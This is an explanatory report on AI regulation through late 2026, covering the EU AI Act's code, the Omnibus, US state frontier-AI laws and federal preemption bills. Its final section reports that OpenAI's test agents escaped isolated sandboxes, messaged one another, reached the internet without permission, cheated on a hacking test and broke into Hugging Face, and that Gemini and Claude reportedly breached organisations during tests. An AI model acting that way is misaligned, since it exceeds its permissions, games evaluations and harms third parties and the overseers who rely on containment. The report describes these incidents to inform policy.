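Much of the detail about powerful models is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it complies in another way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

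Experts can revise a code much faster than legislators can amend a statute, but a code's wording can be vague. One commitment in the EU's code requires a company to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study on how to interpret that commitment. According to the study, which includes a checklist, companies have to divide the work into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

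The code is meant as a stopgap until Europe has technical standards for these models. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, another copy of the text, officials presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows an official standard, but not if it follows only the code.

High-risk systems have no such code, so standards matter much more to their makers. For instance, the Act requires a hiring program to be suitably accurate, and a standard would specify how to measure accuracy. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

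### The 2026 Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The Parliament and the Council signed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
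| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Mostly unchanged |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

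General-purpose models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The delay for hiring and credit software may last much longer than sixteen months in practice. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its maker significantly changes the design after the deadline. If a company sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting those duties. This gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline and then leave them unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

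Legislators moved much faster on sexual images. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under a different law because people had used its AI tool, Grok, to make sexually explicit images of real people. The Commission had not addressed the problem in its draft of the Omnibus, but legislators added a ban that applies from 2 December 2026, less than eleven months after the investigation began. The ban covers apps built for "nudification" and other AI systems that predictably produce such images because their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. Someone who uses a lawful image generator to make such an image also breaks the law.

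The ban came quickly partly because a bill that had to pass by August was already under way. The harm was also easy to see, and few respectable companies wanted to defend it. By contrast, somebody who loses a job because of a biased program may never find out that the program was the cause.

### Why the rules for powerful models came first

In 2024, legislators set the same date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models and for starting most of the high-risk duties, and they separated the two only in 2026. The bans that took effect in February 2025 also mostly concern existing harms. These facts count against reading the new timetable as a decision to put catastrophic risk ahead of existing harms, though people who want to deal with existing harms first could easily read it that way.

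The preamble to the Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Without standards, a small company would have had to guess how much testing was enough or pay consultants to estimate it. The rules for general-purpose models were easier to introduce on time because they apply to far fewer companies. The Commission needed only one code and one enforcement body, its own AI Office.

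This is a good reason for some delay, but the Commission was partly to blame for the lateness. The Act allows it to write "common specifications" when standards are not ready, but according to the preamble, these were late too. The Commission had also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The delay also sets an awkward precedent, because companies supply many of the experts on standards committees, and some of the people who can hold up a standard therefore work for firms that benefit when it is late.

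The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk duties some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as final deadlines. Legislators instead made those deadlines the starting dates. Companies can now plan for known dates, but if the standards are not ready by then, legislators will face the same choice again.

Companies had other reasons to want relief. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* describes complaints that some duties were too complicated for the risk and that others duplicated existing rules on particular products. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the extra time. European leaders had also become more worried about falling behind America and China since 2024. That year Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank,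 blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology, a claim that Bradford disputes.

Some critics of the original Act were still unhappy. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. If she is right, companies will face the same excessive duties in December 2027. But the Omnibus does simplify some duties. It exempts AI in machinery from most of the Act, leaving it to separate rules on machines, and lets more small companies comply in simpler ways.

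Rights groups made the opposite complaint. In November 2025 European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organisations called the wider package, which would also change data protection law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. They won a partial concession on AI. A company can exempt its product in a high-risk area from the high-risk duties if it judges the product harmless enough, but it must record that decision in a public database. The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, but legislators kept it and reduced the information companies must provide.

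According to the Omnibus preamble, the amendments do not reduce protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. That may be true once all the duties apply, but it is not true for someone who applies for a job in 2027. Existing law forbids an employer to discriminate against her, but she may struggle to prove that hiring software discriminated against her. The postponed duties would have required the software's maker to check for bias and keep records that she or a regulator could use.

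Some of the preparation for the Act is unfinished. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some businesses, such as banks that score borrowers, will have to assess how the systems could affect people's rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that the Commission released a draft form for these assessments in November 2026. Under the original timetable, the assessments would have become compulsory three months earlier.

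The duties for hiring software are due to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable three years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Rules for frontier models might have come even later if the legislature had built the law entirely around uses of AI, as the Commission first intended.

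### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order changes. In an extreme case, the Commission can restrict a model or make its developer withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

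The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the Commission. In the Omnibus, legislators urged the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent experts, but did not set aside a budget for it.

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August it sent two sets of requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. One set dealt with catastrophic risk and asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release. The other, which bears on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data.

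OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She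 added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

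This is a slow start by an AI laboratory's standards but not by a regulator's. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger safety rules, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to focus on the few companies that build the most capable models. An association of small technology firms described Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence". But a large fine on OpenAI could start a trade dispute. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law.

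In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several safety groups and researchers raise the more basic objection that the strictest duties rest largely on what developers report about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computation a company used. The Commission appears to accept part of this. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a spokesperson said in September that the Commission was building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself.

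Virkkunen's general reply to critics, quoted in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, is that "Europe anticipated this development". This fairly describes the 2024 Act, which lists loss of control among the risks that developers must manage, but not the 2021 proposal. She has also argued that the Act can keep pace because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's report on the Act's first enforcement test (2026).

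Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover models that a company is still testing. The Act mainly applies to models on the European market and exempts research and testing before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules do not apply during testing. The official argued that they begin to apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

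The preamble to the 2024 Act partly supports both sides. It says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but excludes models used only for research and development before release. On the official's reading, a company like OpenBrain in *AI 2027* could keep its most dangerous model inside its laboratory, and the Act would not apply until the model had escaped.

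## American state AI laws and the attempts to override them

Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act, so American laws on frontier models come from the states. California enacted the first in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. Technology companies, the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws, at first nearly all of them and later mainly those on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

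### The veto of SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the bill that Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI for opposing. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, guard the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the law.

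Bengio, Hinton and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li warned that it would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. OpenAI argued that Congress rather than the states should write such rules.

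Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used for something risky. He wanted a law that was based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could adapt as they changed.

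Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger. But small models would have gone unregulated with or without SB 1047, so this was a better reason to pass a second law than to veto the first. His complaint about the bill's adaptability was weaker, because a state agency would have updated the computation threshold every year from 2027. His point about evidence is harder to dismiss, since nobody in 2024 could show that a model had come close to causing a disaster. However, the companies held most of the evidence and did not have to share it.

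### SB 53 and the duty to disclose

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, partly so that later laws could be based on better evidence. Wiener put many of these recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so a company like OpenBrain in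 *AI 2027* could not escape the law by keeping its best model unreleased.

Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees working on safety who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, even if their employer has broken no law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

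The company still decides how much risk to accept in its framework. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, and nobody outside the company has to check its claims. A company could comply with the law by following a weak framework, though journalists, customers and legislators could at least see that it was weak.

SB 53 is in one respect less adaptable than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Both use the same computation threshold, but under SB 53 no official can change it. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. An outdated threshold would do less harm than under SB 1047, because SB 53 requires less of the companies above it.

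### New York, Illinois and outside checks

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, which meant dropping the ban. The final law still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

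Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire outside auditors. They passed it shortly before a federal bill on the same subject appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If all three laws stay in force, the Illinois audits may show whether outside auditors find problems that companies in California leave out of their own reports.

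An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and an AI standard can become outdated before a legislature meets again. To solve this problem, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee. They published an early version of the idea in December 2019.

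Under their plan, the government decides what result it wants, private regulators work out how to achieve it, and companies must hire one of those regulators. Suppose a state decides that AI models must not help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Three firms apply for licences, each with its own method of testing for this. A developer hires one firm, which can change its tests next month if a new model makes the old ones useless. The state checks the firm's results and can take away its licence, but does not have to rewrite the law when the tests change.

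Hadfield and Clark think this would fix two weaknesses of current regulation. Legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but if they leave the details to industry, companies make moral and political choices that belong to voters. Competition between private regulators would also reward better testing methods.

Competition could reward leniency instead, because the developer chooses and pays its regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to risky ones. A government can catch a lenient regulator fairly easily when failures are common, as with fraudulent bank transactions, but with catastrophes it may have no failures to count until it is too late. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not suit every circumstance.

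SB 813, which California senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version. The attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have a stronger defence in injury lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to take part, but it could leave victims worse off if certificates were easy to get.

### Laws on existing harms

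California passed a law on companion chatbots a few weeks after SB 53. Under SB 243, the operator of an app like Character.AI must have a published procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referring them to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

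These duties respond closely to what happened to Sewell Setzer, whose mother supported the bill. They took effect on 1 January 2026, the same month Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case. Unlike the settlement, the law also covers their competitors. It is much more specific than SB 53 because legislators knew which product had done harm and could ask what might have helped. It may do little for a teenager who lies about his age. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children off many companion chatbots.

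Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May they replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

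| State law | Introduced | Signed | In force | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Amended in early 2026 |
| California SB 243 | January 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | None yet |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | Never in its original form | Replaced May 2026 |

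Both California laws went from introduction to enforcement in about a year, while the EU's rules for hiring software will take more than six and a half years. This comparison overstates California's advantage, because its laws are narrower and do not depend on new technical standards. Colorado attempted rules closer to the EU's for high-risk systems and also postponed them.

### A moratorium and an executive order

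In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state laws regulating AI. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, praised the light regulation of the internet in the Clinton years and cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent.

That Act was much narrower, since it blocked only certain state taxes, at first for three years. States could still pass other internet laws, and in 2002 California became the first to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Every other state eventually passed a similar law, but Congress never passed a general one. Under a moratorium like the one proposed for AI, California could not have passed that first law.

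On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have taken power from the states without adding any federal safeguards. In November Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried again through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes a consumer advocate who responded that federal law should be "a regulatory floor". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

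Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, pointed out that a president cannot abolish state laws. Under the order, the administration could only threaten states with lawsuits and lost money. To overturn a state law, it would still need a judge to find that the law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute.

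The threats may have had some effect. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the law before any court ruled, though legislators had already been struggling with it for two years. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, a bill that resembled SB 53 and added child protection plans for chatbots. The administration wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

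On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to do this. By then, two House members were offering states something in return for having their laws overridden.

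### The June draft and its three-year limit

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits at least twice a year by licensed private firms, much as Hadfield and Clark had proposed. In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI.

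The federal rules would override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. They would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said in a press release from Obernolte's office (2026) that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make America fall behind China.

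The preemption would have ended after three years under Section 121 of the draft, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Trahan's office. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), as published by Trahan's office, also ends the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents after three years unless Congress renews them. Companies that wanted to keep the preemption and campaigners who wanted to keep the duties would therefore both have had a reason to bargain before the deadline. If they failed, the states would have regained their powers when the federal duties expired.

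Trahan's office (2026) cited the 1998 children's privacy law as a precedent because state attorneys general enforce it alongside the federal government. The office argued that sharing enforcement this way would keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure" for AI. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), drew a different lesson from the internet, saying that for two decades state lawmakers had stood up for families against technology companies while Congress stalled. The states' $17 billion settlement with Meta two months later supports his claim.

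On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. The legislators feared that companies would use the clause to challenge laws it was not meant to cover, because, for example, a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child can also affect how a developer trains the chatbot.

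### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The bill would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about it. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

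These limits would cover a laboratory that spends billions of dollars but sells little, which SB 53's main duties would miss. The verifier could see confidential records and would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. No state law gives an official this power over a frontier model.

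The verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. The immunity might persuade firms to take on the work, but it would remove one of their better reasons to be careful. The government could still revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or models it had approved turned out to be unsafe.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk, namely transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The bill would not preempt laws protecting children, general consumer and privacy laws, or rules for businesses that use AI. Trahan's office says the change satisfied the main objection of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill.

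They also dropped the three-year limit, so Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Some reports have confused the two bills on this point. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, attributes the June draft's three-year preemption to the "Frontier AI Act". ARI complained that the FRONTIER Act's preemption would start at once, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop.

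The wording has other problems. Trahan's office says the clause is meant to cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but "new" obligations could mean only those that states impose later, which would spare SB 53. A state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, might survive because it does not concern disclosure, audits or reports, so California might be able to ban a model but not to require a safety plan for it.

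The preemption would also cover more companies than the federal duties do. It would protect anyone who builds an AI model, however small, while the duties begin at 10^26 operations. If a company trained a small model on data about viruses, the FRONTIER Act would not require it to publish a safety plan, and no state could require one either.

Officials could not close this gap by lowering the threshold. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review it at least every two years but could only raise it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the EU's threshold, but Congress would have to amend the American law to cover such a model.

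### Trahan's change to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would replace this with floor preemption. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones. A state could make rules for the company with the small virus model, because any rule is more protective than none. Trahan has not yet published the full text.

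| Federal attempt | State laws it would override | Duration | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years | Senate removed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | No expiry date | Lawsuits and funding threats |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Those it considers too burdensome | Not specified | No statute |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those on model development | Three years | Sponsors split it up |
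| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No expiry date | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Weaker laws on the same subjects | Not yet known | Summary only |

A federal floor is easy to apply when state and federal law differ in only one way. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were fifteen days, New York's 72 hours would clearly be more protective. A state law that allowed thirty days but required reports on many more kinds of incident would be harder to judge. Unless Congress says who decides such cases, the courts will have to decide them, and companies will not know for years which rules they must follow.

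### The argument over one national rule

Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers debated preemption in Washington on 1 December. Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. Keith reports that all three wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about who should provide it.

Schruers argued that companies need one consistent standard. Some states make websites verify their users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Each state might define an AI product differently, and a small company might leave a state because it could not afford to comply.

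These costs are real, but the FRONTIER Act would do little to reduce them. It leaves online child safety to the states, and its main duties apply to companies that spend billions of dollars. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days can send both reports within 72 hours. The case for uniform rules is strongest for small businesses that use AI, but these bills mostly leave the regulation of that use to the states.

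CCIA's chief economist also estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it is not independent. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

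Fiefia defended the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and let Congress copy the good ones. He called three years "a lifetime in AI", which is fair if the length of tasks models can handle keeps doubling every four months. States are also quicker than Congress. California, for example, passed SB 53 within nine months of its introduction.

States can learn less from experimenting with laws on catastrophic risk than with laws on chatbots or fraud, because they cannot compare the number of catastrophes before and after a law. They can still find out whether companies follow their safety frameworks, or whether auditors catch false statements. A mistake in one state's law may also affect everyone, since a developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas. Congress therefore has a better claim to write rules for frontier models than for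 most uses of AI.

Fiefia partly accepts this. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophes that cross state lines, though he plans to bring back his own bill on safety plans and incident reports. Butler said Congress should adopt the strongest protections states have tried. He argued that a strong enough federal law could serve as a common standard, and that courts could deal with any direct conflicts in the ordinary way.

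Part of the choice is when to preempt state laws. At a discussion in May, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). But if Congress preempts too early, it may lock in the wrong rule, as it did with the definitions in the 1996 Telecommunications Act. It would be safest to put federal duties into force before overriding the state laws they replace. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does the reverse, since its frameworks would not be compulsory until a year after it became law.

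### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an exit poll it cites said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Democrats also won six more governorships, so states may pass more AI laws while Congress argues about overriding them.

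Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new AI with little human involvement, the process at the centre of *AI 2027*. She could probably get it through the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

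In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the start of December, the House had not passed the bill. If it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January, a member will have to reintroduce it. At the December debate, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, Butler did not expect one, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be substantial.

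New York's law takes effect in January, when California's Department of Technology also begins its yearly reviews of SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists Wiener among the new members of the House, so he will not be in the state senate to act on the department's recommendations. He will represent the San Francisco district of Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047.

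## The agent incidents of 2026 and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to. By the end of November, the heads of several AI companies had called for slower progress, six companies had voluntarily signed a safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic had chosen to postpone training its next model.

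### How the agents got out of a test

An agent is a model that can use software tools and carry out a long task by itself. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which required them to find and use security flaws in software. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, on isolated virtual computers without free internet access.

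According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave each other messages and get online. They shared discoveries, divided up the work, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

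Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. They kept going because some had read a research paper about the test and inferred that the grading program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra work did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's technical report and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* supply most of the dates below.

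| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI shuts down the internal service the agents were misusing |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
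| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| Late August | The European Commission asks AI developers for information |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
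| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic more questions |

### How quickly companies and governments responded

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the problem about eight weeks before the company told the public. One team noticed the message board in May, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response, who were not on that team, still did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

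Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but it was an awkward case for the police. American computer crime law mainly punishes intentional break-ins, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A civil lawsuit for negligence would fit the facts better.

The European Commission's new powers over general-purpose models took effect three weeks after the break-in, and the Commission used them before the end of August. This quick response was mostly luck, because legislators had chosen the date in 2024. The AI Act also may not cover a model that a company is only testing.

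California's SB 53 already set a deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is therefore arguable whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Congress had passed no law in response by early December, nearly five months later.

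Other companies took longer to disclose incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several, including one in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it. Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed 141,000 past test runs, and it announced this nine days after OpenAI's admission.

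A reporting deadline would not necessarily have helped in such cases. If the deadline is counted from when a company discovers an incident, a company that never checks its records won't miss it, so a law would also have to require companies to check.

### An existing harm and a warning

The break-in was an existing harm, since a company had to clean up after it. But the model behind most of it was not on sale, so a law covering only products would not have applied to it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and that the economic cost was minimal. The break-in still alarmed him because he thinks more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

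Aviation investigators similarly study near misses between aircraft, because the same mistake could kill hundreds of people next time. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the result of a collision, the behaviour of a much more capable agent is unknown.

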